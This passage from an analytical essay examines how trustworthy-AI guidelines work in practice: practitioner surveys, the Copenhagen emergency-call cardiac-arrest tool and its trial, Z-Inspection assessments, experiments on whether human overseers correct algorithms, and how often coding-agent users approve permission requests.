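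The sample was small, and the researchers found it through their own contacts and the interviewees' introductions. One of the ten was a practitioner from their own research group, whose trial interview they kept in the data. Even so, *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) found similar reasons for caring about trustworthy AI among people who work more closely with the code. It surveyed 23 practitioners and interviewed another 11, using the expert group's definitions. The reasons they agreed with most were to avoid breaking the law and to improve the product's overall quality. They agreed least that it would help keep users, which eight of them rejected.

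The researchers selected these 34 people because they had at least a basic knowledge of trustworthy AI or had dealt with it at work. Yet only 18 had encountered transparency as an issue in their projects, and 17 had encountered security. Privacy was the most common issue, reported by 20 people, and fairness the least common, reported by 13. Baldassarre and colleagues suspect that practitioners sometimes fail to recognise such issues. A developer who reports no security problems may have worked on a safe project or may not have looked for any.

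### What has changed since 2022

All of this might be out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It reviews 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for these concerns.) All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft makes one of the fairness tools that the review discusses.

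Researchers report a clear change in how companies explain their models. In studies from before 2022, team members improvised explanations without guidance or support from the organisation. Hong and colleagues, for example, interviewed 22 practitioners with experience in explainable AI and found that people in every role were inventing their own methods. Since 2023, researchers have more often found explicit goals, repeatable procedures and internal audits. German practitioners told Habiba and colleagues about formal explainability requirements from regulators, clients, risk managers and internal ethics policies. Developers also adapt SHAP and similar tools to highlight what a particular audience needs to know.

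Documentation has also improved considerably. Between 2018 and 2022 teams often kept no records relevant to responsible AI, because few people saw the need and nobody rewarded the work. In 2020, a quarter of the respondents in the Finnish-led survey had little or no documentation of any kind. Passi and Jackson found that poor records of how a team had chosen its input variables and performance measures left the evaluation results ambiguous. In later studies, designated staff documented how models performed, and some companies kept internal databases of failures that users had reported. In two of these studies, some employees' performance targets included good documentation.

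For their main statement about explainability, Deng and colleagues cite seven studies from the earlier period and seven from the later one. These studies involved different companies, countries and questions, so part of the change between the periods could come from who agreed to an interview. Vaast made a firmer comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. But this is evidence about attitudes, and companies' products may not have changed with them.

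#### The barriers that remain

Companies still face the old obstacles to responsible AI work. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, practitioners lacked the expertise or training for this work, even when it was part of their job. More than 120 studies describe companies that give it a lower priority than other AI development. The teams are short of staff and often have to fit their evaluations into a launch schedule that others set. Startups find this harder than large technology companies, which may have a dedicated team.

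Developers can make mistakes with good tools when they do not understand them. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists who put too much trust in charts from interpretability tools they did not fully understand, and used the charts to explain away suspicious behaviour in their models. Researchers found the same pattern repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, after the tools had become common. Large language models have made this problem worse because they can produce so many different outputs, and because teams that build on somebody else's model often have a limited understanding of what it can do.

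More than 100 studies also found that tools and guidelines were too abstract or did not fit the product. A 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 executives suggests that this is because the guidelines big technology companies publish do not correspond to particular stages of development. The available tools mostly evaluate a model's output and offer little help at the start, when a team decides what to predict and which data to use. Users usually become involved only after the core features are final, when it is expensive to change the product if they wanted something else.

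Documentation is difficult because different teams follow different standards, it is often unclear who is responsible, and developers may change a model faster than anyone can update its description. Practitioners also worry that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise. This worry seems reasonable if employees have to meet a documentation target, since counting documents is easier than judging whether they would help anyone find a fault.

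#### People who work with AI but do not build it

Most of this evidence comes from people close to development. The findings are less encouraging among people who mainly run, secure or sell systems. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through their own professional networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and three in data analytics. The others had jobs such as customer support and product design, and none was a machine-learning engineer. All worked for organisations that already used AI in their core business.

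Thirteen of the fifteen named the explainability of AI models as a key challenge. This is consistent with the review, because a company can have a formal procedure for explaining models and still find them hard to explain. But it suggests that the explanations were not reaching everyone who had to rely on a system. Thirteen also described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. Eleven complained that there were no specific standards for trustworthy AI, and eight that there were no tools for assessing it.

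Ten interviewees said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Under the guidelines, deployers should check the system against the requirements, but they cannot do so if they have to trust the supplier's word. Three interviewees saw the company that provides or develops the AI as accountable for it. In the 2020 survey, a third of respondents wanted to pass responsibility to the users instead, and when the parties to a contract hold these opposing views, nobody checks the system.

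The researchers interviewed only fifteen people, all from their own networks, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common these problems are. Several topics were outside some interviewees' work, and McCormack and colleagues relied mainly on the analysts and IT specialists for the technical questions. The interviews are most useful as a reminder that a developer and a customer may describe the same product very differently.

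### What self-reports can establish

Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, though some studies used more than one method. In three, researchers observed and questioned people at work, and only two included a controlled experiment. The reviewers chose studies that involved practitioners directly, which excluded research based only on code or finished products. Still, almost everything known about practice inside these companies comes from what their employees have told researchers.

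Employees do not always know the answer. A product manager may not know that the engineers have stopped logging predictions. Employees may also understand the question differently, as when companies took "transparency" to mean that their own developers understood the model. Two respondents could both say they have a "fallback plan" when one means a procedure that staff rehearse twice a year and the other means the phone number of the engineer who wrote the software.

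Interviews can miss mistakes that practitioners do not know they are making. The data scientists who misread their interpretability charts could have truthfully told an interviewer that they used an explainability tool, and a researcher would have counted this as progress. Similarly, half of the organisations believed that nobody could misuse their systems, but their answer is good evidence only of that belief, not of whether the systems were safe.

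Self-reports could exaggerate both the progress and the obstacles. People may fear trouble if they describe a failure at their company. But many of the interviewees in this literature work on responsible AI themselves, and few specialists think their field has enough staff and money.

Interpreting interview answers is another source of error. Two members of Baldassarre's team independently sorted 23 quotations by theme. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.259, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences, as is usual, but the low score shows how much the choice of theme can depend on who reads the quotation. Simple counts, such as how many respondents had encountered transparency, do not have this problem.

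Companies' admissions of shortcomings are more credible than their favourable answers. Few people would falsely report a lack of documentation, so the 26% who admitted to one in 2020 are probably a minimum for the companies in that survey. The 48% who reported having a fallback plan are more likely a maximum, since some of those plans would not have worked. Researchers who examined the work itself, as in the GitHub projects described earlier, found less encouraging results than those from recent interviews.

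An experiment could show whether documentation is useful, which interviews cannot settle. For instance, a company might give a documentation template to a random half of its teams, plant the same fault in every team's model, and time how long a newcomer takes to find the cause. Companies have little reason to volunteer for such a test, because it could slow down their developers and might produce an embarrassing result.

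### Whether "gap" is the right word

Many researchers call the distance between guidelines and practice a gap. In November 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel challenged this description in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They object that it makes principles look like finished instructions that developers fail to carry out because of ignorance, weak commitment or poor management. In their account, people work out what a principle requires while dealing with particular data, users and technical problems, and what they learn changes how they understand the principle. Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis made a similar argument in 2025 in *The Gaps that Never Were*.

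Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems against human trafficking, including software developers, investigators, researchers and people who support survivors. They chose this field because most people in it are committed to ending exploitation, so the usual explanation, that companies put profit first, does not work well there. Any disagreement among them about what responsible AI requires must therefore have another cause.

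Two interviewees both wanted to protect victims but disagreed about how to handle data. One, whose organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims, worried about exposing them to an abuser who might be looking over their shoulder. The chatbot therefore had no accounts, stored no internet addresses and included a button for leaving quickly. The other, an investigator who searched the dark web, worried about failing to find victims and wanted to combine as much data as possible, on the grounds that exploiters "have no right to privacy".

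The researchers distinguish four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. People may not notice it, or they may notice it but judge something else more important. If they want to act, they may lack the time or authority, or leave it to somebody else. A concern that influences the design may survive only in part, or be lost when the project ends. One developer of a tool for detecting forced labour wanted to spend time with its future users but had neither the money nor the contacts, and the prototype remained unfinished. Other tools fell out of use after staff left.

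This scheme fits the evidence from ordinary software companies fairly well. The respondents who thought misuse impossible had not perceived a problem. The Finnish executives had heard of the ethical requirements but judged them less important than what customers would pay for. Many of the practitioners in the 2026 review wanted to do more but lacked the staff or time. Where documentation turns into box-ticking, the ethical concern has survived only in part. Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right that these different failures need different remedies. An ethics course might help a team that has never thought about misuse, but it will not help one whose manager refuses to delay a launch by two weeks.

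Their argument is weaker for requirements that a company can meet by producing something definite, such as a fallback plan. Developers may disagree in good faith about what respect for autonomy means in a chatbot, but whether a fallback plan exists is a matter of fact. In 2020, about half of the organisations could not report having one, and it is accurate to call that a "gap" whatever the cause.

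The 2020 survey also roughly tests the idea that people's understanding of responsibility develops through their work. If it does, people at companies that build AI should have answered differently from people at companies that build other software, but the researchers noticed no such difference. The test is weak because the questions were general and some of the companies may have had little experience with AI. The views of the 26 practitioners whom Vaast interviewed twice changed over three years, which fits the idea better. But news coverage and new company policies could explain that change just as well as their work could.

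Do-Ngoc and Carmel also rely on self-reports. They did not observe anyone at work or interview any survivors, and they do not claim that their 14 interviewees represent the field. When they trace how concerns are "lost or weakened", they still compare what somebody thought right with what the organisation built. They mainly dispute the assumption that there is a single gap with a single cause. Vakkuri and colleagues measured a gap but had much less evidence about its causes, so the two positions are compatible.

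Suppose the loan software has no working fallback if the feed of credit records fails. Perhaps the developers never considered that the feed could fail. Perhaps they raised the problem, but their manager kept the release date or the bank would not assign officers to score files by hand. Or an engineer may have written a good procedure that nobody has opened since she left. Applicants would wait just as long in each case, but in the last one the company would tick "yes" on a questionnaire.

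## An emergency-call system assessed against the requirements

A machine-learning tool at Copenhagen's emergency medical service analyses calls to 112, the emergency number, and alerts the dispatcher when the patient has probably suffered a cardiac arrest. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial and a large group of experts assessed it against the EU guidelines, so the evidence about it is more direct than employees' own accounts.

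### How the tool works

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher depends on what a bystander says. Once she recognises an arrest, she can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. But *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) reports that dispatchers in Copenhagen had been missing about a quarter of arrests. Each dispatcher handled only 10 to 20 arrests a year, so they had little practice.

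Stig Nikolaj Blomberg's research team at the emergency service commissioned a start-up to build the tool because ready-made speech software could not handle poor sound and distressed callers. A neural network transcribes the call, and a second model uses the text to estimate how likely a cardiac arrest is, updating the estimate every second. If a caller says her husband is unconscious, the estimate rises. If she adds that his lips are blue, it passes a fixed threshold and an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The tool displays only alerts, so its output never contradicts a dispatcher's suspicion of an arrest.

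An earlier version also analysed background sounds, because the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest is a strong sign of one. Passing buses and dragged chairs set off too many false alarms, so the developers restricted the tool to words. They also accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer arrests, because they judged a missed arrest to be more harmful. The expert group wants developers to document the reasons for such trade-offs, but Zicari and colleagues could not find a justification for the balance the developers had chosen.

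The researchers first tested the tool on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and its median time to recognition was ten seconds shorter. But the start-up had trained the model on calls from the same year and service, so this test could not show whether it would still work later. In the 2018 and 2019 trial, the same unaltered model analysed live calls, which provided external validation on later calls, though not in another place.

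| Measure | Tool, 2014 calls | Dispatchers, 2014 calls | Tool, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests caught) | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity (share of other calls that raised no alarm) | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

*A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems* gives the sensitivity and specificity for 2014, and the trial report *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures for live calls. Judged on accuracy alone, the tool passed a demanding test, because it was as accurate on live calls as on old recordings.

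### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group, while in the other the system only recorded when it would have appeared. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it they were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. They had an hour of training and a month to get used to the alerts.

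The program assigned 5,242 calls. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because the national cardiac arrest registry showed that no arrest had occurred. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
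| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the alert was on the screen. If the dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would also have recognised the other 296 arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average.

The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of ten percentage points, the tool's advantage over dispatchers in the earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the tool had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 points.

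A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from two percentage points worse to seven better, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit. At the control group's rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests without alerts, and they missed 22 with them. The true benefit could also be slightly larger than the measured one, because the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls and may have learned from the alerts they saw. It is unknown whether the alerts saved any lives. Blomberg's team told the assessors that a study of survival would have had to cover several cities or run for about eight years.

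### Problems that the accuracy figures hid

The system's specificity was 97.4%, but fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts were false, so a dispatcher could expect about four in five to be wrong.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which might be acceptable for a condition this deadly. But the decision depends on how many ambulances the city can spare, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

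The sensitivity figure also left out the calls that the tool never analysed. The servers were too small for the workload, so the tool processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. The downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the tool would have caught about 64% of all arrests in the period, fewer than the dispatchers caught alone. This case shows why the expert group treats reliability separately from accuracy. The fallback plan was simple because the dispatchers could carry on as they had before.

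### The Z-Inspection assessment

Z-Inspection is a three-phase procedure for applying the EU guidelines to a particular system. A group of computer scientists began work on it in late 2018, found that they could not judge medical or ethical questions alone, and recruited experts who could.

1. **Set-up.** The organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team and decide what the assessment will cover.
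2. **Assess.** The team writes scenarios of how people use the system and lists possible problems in its own words. It then matches each problem to the guidelines' principles and requirements, and checks the owners' claims against evidence.
3. **Resolve.** The team makes recommendations and, where necessary, arranges for someone to monitor the system over time.

About 30 people took part in the assessment phase in Copenhagen, including philosophers, cardiologists, lawyers, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives. Blomberg's team presented the tool and answered questions in workshops. The experts then split into four working groups (ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning) so that no single view would dominate. Their main difficulty was that they kept finding more issues. They merged their results into ten issues and nine conflicts between values.

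Zicari and colleagues excluded the start-up because of its commercial interest, but Blomberg and another researcher from the trial co-wrote the assessment, which they call both independent and a self-assessment. They also left checking the claims for a later paper, so much of what they published in 2021 is a well-organised list of questions. The main exception is the trial, whose results they reproduced from anonymised data.

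#### Dispatchers' trust and agency

To explain why the alerts made so little difference, Zicari and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may have distrusted the tool, grown tired of false alarms or failed to see how urgent an alert was. They also wonder whether the dispatchers, whom Blomberg's team had consulted about the alert's design, preferred one that put little pressure on them. These were untested hypotheses, and the trial did not measure trust, but the first recommendation states as fact that lack of trust affected the trial's outcome. The small room for improvement explains much of the result, and distrust is needed only to explain the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert.

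The assessors' most useful finding on human agency is that nobody had clearly defined the tool's role. The dispatchers did not know whether they should normally defer to it or would have to justify ignoring an alert. The assessors saw a dilemma in requiring dispatchers to obey the tool. It catches more cardiac arrests than people do, so the rule would probably save some patients, but it would also take the decision away from the people responsible for it.

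They also write that the tool "clearly decreases the dispatchers' autonomy". The trial gives this claim little support, because dispatchers made nearly the same decisions with and without alerts. The expert group had worried mostly about people trusting a machine too much, but the evidence from Copenhagen suggests that dispatchers made little use of the tool's advice.

#### Callers and languages

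The assessors learned in a workshop that the tool missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was not with the patient, did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect. Its speech model could process only Danish and matched English speech to Danish words. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so the tool could well perform worse than they do with callers who speak those languages. The overall sensitivity of 85% is an average over all callers and does not show these differences.

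It is unclear how much worse the system performed, because Zicari and colleagues give no error rates by language. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention a report that Swedish and English speakers were well represented. The training calls were mostly about older men, which may or may not be a bias, since older men are also the most common patients. Separate error rates for each group would resolve both questions, although some groups would be very small.

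The assessors recommend more representative training data or, failing that, a warning to dispatchers when a call is unlike those the start-up used to train the model. The warning would be much quicker to introduce. Dispatchers can already hear when a caller is speaking English rather than Danish, and only need to be told that the tool is unreliable for such calls.

#### Explanations

Dispatchers saw the alert but not the words that had triggered it, so they had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one. Callers did not know that software was analysing their conversation, which falls short of the simplest part of the transparency requirement. The assessors could not inspect the model because it belonged to the start-up, with which they had no contact and no confidentiality agreement.

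They recommend SHAP or a similar method to show which words mattered most. This might help, but a dispatcher would have little time to read the explanation during an emergency call. Another trial could compare alerts with and without explanations.

#### What became of the tool

The emergency service put the tool into production in autumn 2020. The trial had ended months earlier without showing a significant benefit, but its results were not published until January 2021. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool as in use, and a 2023 review of Z-Inspection still lists it as deployed.

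When Zicari and colleagues assessed the tool, it did not have a CE marking, the sign that a medical device conforms to EU law. They thought the tool very likely counted as a medical device and advised Blomberg's team to ask the authorities. They also asked how much improvement a service should require before adopting an AI system, but did not propose an answer. One could defend the decision to keep the tool on the grounds that an ignored alert does little harm. The trial did not examine whether false alerts distract dispatchers from the caller, which would weaken that argument.

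### What outside assessment costs and what it can settle

The 2023 review *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues) draws on five assessments, four of them in healthcare. It recommends teams of 10 to 20 experts and gives an example with 15. If each contributed 40 hours, the assessment would take 600 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. A larger team, of more than 40 experts, assessed a tool that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients. They reported over 50 issues in such different vocabularies that the organisers wrote software to find the duplicates.

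The experts are unpaid volunteers, which keeps them independent but limits what they can do. In these assessments they had too few qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or red teaming, so they could say little about resistance to attack. They also had no specialists in how people interact with machines. This was the most important gap in Copenhagen, because the system's accuracy was good but it was unclear what dispatchers did with its alerts.

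An assessment also relies on the good faith of the system's owners, who request it, supply the information and decide whether to follow the advice. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how people would use their system, so they now ask owners for claims precise enough to check. "The tool supports dispatchers" is too vague, but the trial could have tested the claim that "dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests when they see an alert". They compare their role to that of scientific peer reviewers, outsiders whose advice is not binding.

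#### A heathland monitor in Fryslân

The Dutch province of Fryslân has to monitor biodiversity, but ecologists survey its heathland by hand only about once a decade. To get results more often, the province commissioned a model that uses satellite images to estimate how far grass has overgrown the heather, a sign of nitrogen pollution. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team assessed the prototype between May 2022 and January 2023, using Z-Inspection together with FRAIA, a Dutch government questionnaire on fundamental rights.

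The technical group, unlike the assessors in Copenhagen, had access to the code and data, so it could settle several questions. Each pixel covered at least ten metres, too coarse to identify anyone, which removed the privacy concern. The developers had put neighbouring patches of land in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the accuracy. They had also counted a prediction as correct if the model and the ecologist agreed on whether grass covered more than half an area, although the model distinguishes six levels of cover. Ecologists had no clear way to report errors, and nobody had decided how to monitor the model's performance.

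The group could not establish how robust the model was, because the last ground survey was years older than the satellite images and there was nothing current to compare the predictions with. More discussion among experts could not have replaced a new survey. Boonstra and colleagues suggest doing the next survey twice, once with an ecologist who has not seen the model's output and once with another who explicitly checks it.

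They conclude that Z-Inspection is most suitable for high-risk systems because it needs so much time and expertise. A prototype that maps grass is not obviously high-risk, though it gave civil servants a safe case to learn from. In June 2024, 17 months after the assessment ended, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Heathgrass Monitor* entry still listed the system as "In development". Under risk management, the province had written only that risk management was an integral part of the Z-Inspection. But a finished assessment cannot detect new errors, and this one included a warning that the province needed a way to detect them.

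### The case against self-assessment, and for it

Few organisations will recruit 15 experts for every product, and the expert group's assessment list is a cheaper alternative. Critics, including Vetter and colleagues, object that developers assess their own systems and nobody checks the answers. The list is also so general that many questions did not apply to the systems Vetter's team assessed. Questions about cyberattacks, for example, were irrelevant to devices with no internet connection. The team still considers the list a good starting point for deciding what to examine.

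The Slovak researchers Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, have used the list with a number of organisations and would keep it as the core of an assessment. They complain that it divides people too crudely into users, subjects and society, and that the advice it produces, such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", doesn't tell developers specifically what to do. They propose three additions.

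- **A map of stakeholders** shows how strongly the system affects each group and how aware the group is of this. A group that the system affects strongly but that knows little about it needs the most attention. Callers in Copenhagen might belong here.
- **A map of data flows** shows where the data comes from, where it goes and whose rights it affects.
- **A risk table** gives each risk a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5, names the people affected and sets out a countermeasure. For a facial recognition system, the researchers scored over-reliance by operators at 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and proposed training on the cases in which the system fails.

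A risk table might have helped in Copenhagen if it had included the risk that a dispatcher ignores a correct alert. The list's question about over-reliance covers the opposite risk. But the developers would still choose the scores, so these additions make self-assessment more thorough but not independent. Gavornik and colleagues therefore also want outside facilitators, partly to prevent "ethics bluewashing", in which a company takes superficial measures and presents itself as ethical. They work as facilitators themselves, and their evidence is their own experience rather than a comparison of assessments with and without the additions.

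Besides being cheaper, self-assessment is done by insiders, who know the system, have access to the code and can start before the design is final. They can also learn from it. Dutch public bodies applied the FRAIA questionnaire to 15 of their own algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to Utrecht University (2024), which helped run the pilot. Facilitators told the Government of the Netherlands (2024) that employees from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields until the sessions brought them together. The facilitators hoped that organisations could eventually run the sessions without them. Facilitators are likely to think well of their own sessions, but a lawyer and a programmer who have never discussed a system can easily overlook a problem that either would have recognised if they had talked.

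The Copenhagen trial is the strongest argument for letting insiders examine their own system. The people who had commissioned the tool ran the trial and published its disappointing result. Random assignment and an independent registry made it hard for them to bias the result in the tool's favour, and the assessors could confirm the findings without access to the model. The assessment list does not require a test of this kind, so a developer can complete it without finding out whether the system helps the people who use it.

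## Experiments on whether human overseers correct an algorithm

The human agency requirement assumes that a person who can override an AI system will do so when the system errs. The dispatchers in Copenhagen could override theirs, and in some calls they missed a cardiac arrest although a correct alert was on the screen. Experiments can show whether people override wrong outputs and accept correct ones.

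Human overseers can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. The expert group warns in its questions about over-reliance, known as automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, as when a loan officer rejects a reliable applicant because the software rated her a high risk, and errors of omission, as when the officer misses a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

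*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Either measure can mislead on its own, because an officer could catch all the software's mistakes by reversing every decision, or avoid overturning any correct decisions by reversing none.

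### When review adds more errors than it removes

In an invented example, the loan software decides 1,000 applications and gets 10% of them wrong. Officers review every decision, correct 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions. They leave 70 of the 100 errors in place and introduce 45 new ones among the 900 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 115 wrong decisions, 15 more than without any review.

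Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). With an error rate of 10%, *c* must be more than nine times *w*, so reviewers who overturn 5% of correct outputs must catch more than 45% of the errors to reduce the total.

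The result also depends on how good the software is. This is what the same officers would do to three different systems, each deciding 1,000 applications:

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 40 | 180 |

Human reviewers improve the worst of the three systems and make the other two worse. A bank that buys more accurate software may therefore need more careful reviewers than before, or should send them only the doubtful cases.

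The table counts all errors as equal, but some may do more harm than others. At an error rate of 10%, the review would still be worthwhile if each error it removed did more than one and a half times as much harm as each error it added. A developer has to know both of the reviewers' rates to make this calculation. The expert group's rule that less human oversight calls for more testing doesn't require developers to know either rate.

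### Hiring and lending with fair and biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, with or without AI advice.

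The researchers needed applicants whose performance they already knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to do two tasks. In the task representing a job, people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the task representing a loan, each person received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could then return any amount to the lender, including nothing. On average, people completed 61 sums and paid back 108 units.

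The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were about 91% to 92% accurate and the fair models about 85%, though these figures may be too high because the researchers did not set aside test data.

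In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking took part as deciders. They first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, then chose between two applicants 12 times. Those with AI advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each decider's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

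| Advice | Deciders | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Favoured neither | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The deciders made little use of the advice. Even when the AI rated the first applicant two grades higher than the second, they chose the first only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and because they did not, they earned no more than the people who had no AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so the warning did not make them noticeably more sceptical.

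Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the deciders showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This describes their overall behaviour well, but people can ignore most of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. The grades affected choices even after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics, and the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

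The deciders' own biases also influenced their choices. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues write that deciders overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. However, stated preferences had about the same influence on choices in all three groups, and someone who prefers men will often agree with a model biased towards men even if they ignore it. The safest interpretation is that the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of people's prejudices.

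The experiment is a limited test of oversight. The deciders chose between two people rather than reviewing a decision the system had already made, so the results do not provide the two rates in the loan example. Deciders earned only about €4 to €6 on average, much less than a bad loan would cost a bank. Because pay depended on performance and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two, some deciders may have noticed its bias and accepted it for the money, in which case a clearer warning would not have changed their minds.

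Interviews with 13 of the participants support this last possibility. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well, and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight as one of the protections against discrimination. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), advises policymakers not to assume that human oversight will cancel out an AI's bias. It recommends that organisations write guidelines for overriding the AI, show overseers data on their own performance and biases, and monitor the final decisions as well as the model. These are plausible remedies for the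 problems the interviewees described, but the experiment did not test them.

### What users of coding agents approve

Software developers now oversee AI many times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it often has to ask permission before it acts. This is what the expert group calls human-in-the-loop oversight, and the companies that make the agents can count how often people approve.

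*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if that share of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown.

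To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

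Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so having them review every request as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers' own files were also not at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. More importantly, the company did not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped a harmless command. The experiment therefore gives *c* but not *w*, and a check that blocked every command would have scored even better on *c*.

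Many developers no longer review individual actions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, in which new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (9%, up from 5%). They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent. The usage figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

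#### What developers report about their own care

People report paying more attention than the experiment suggests they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that constant requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

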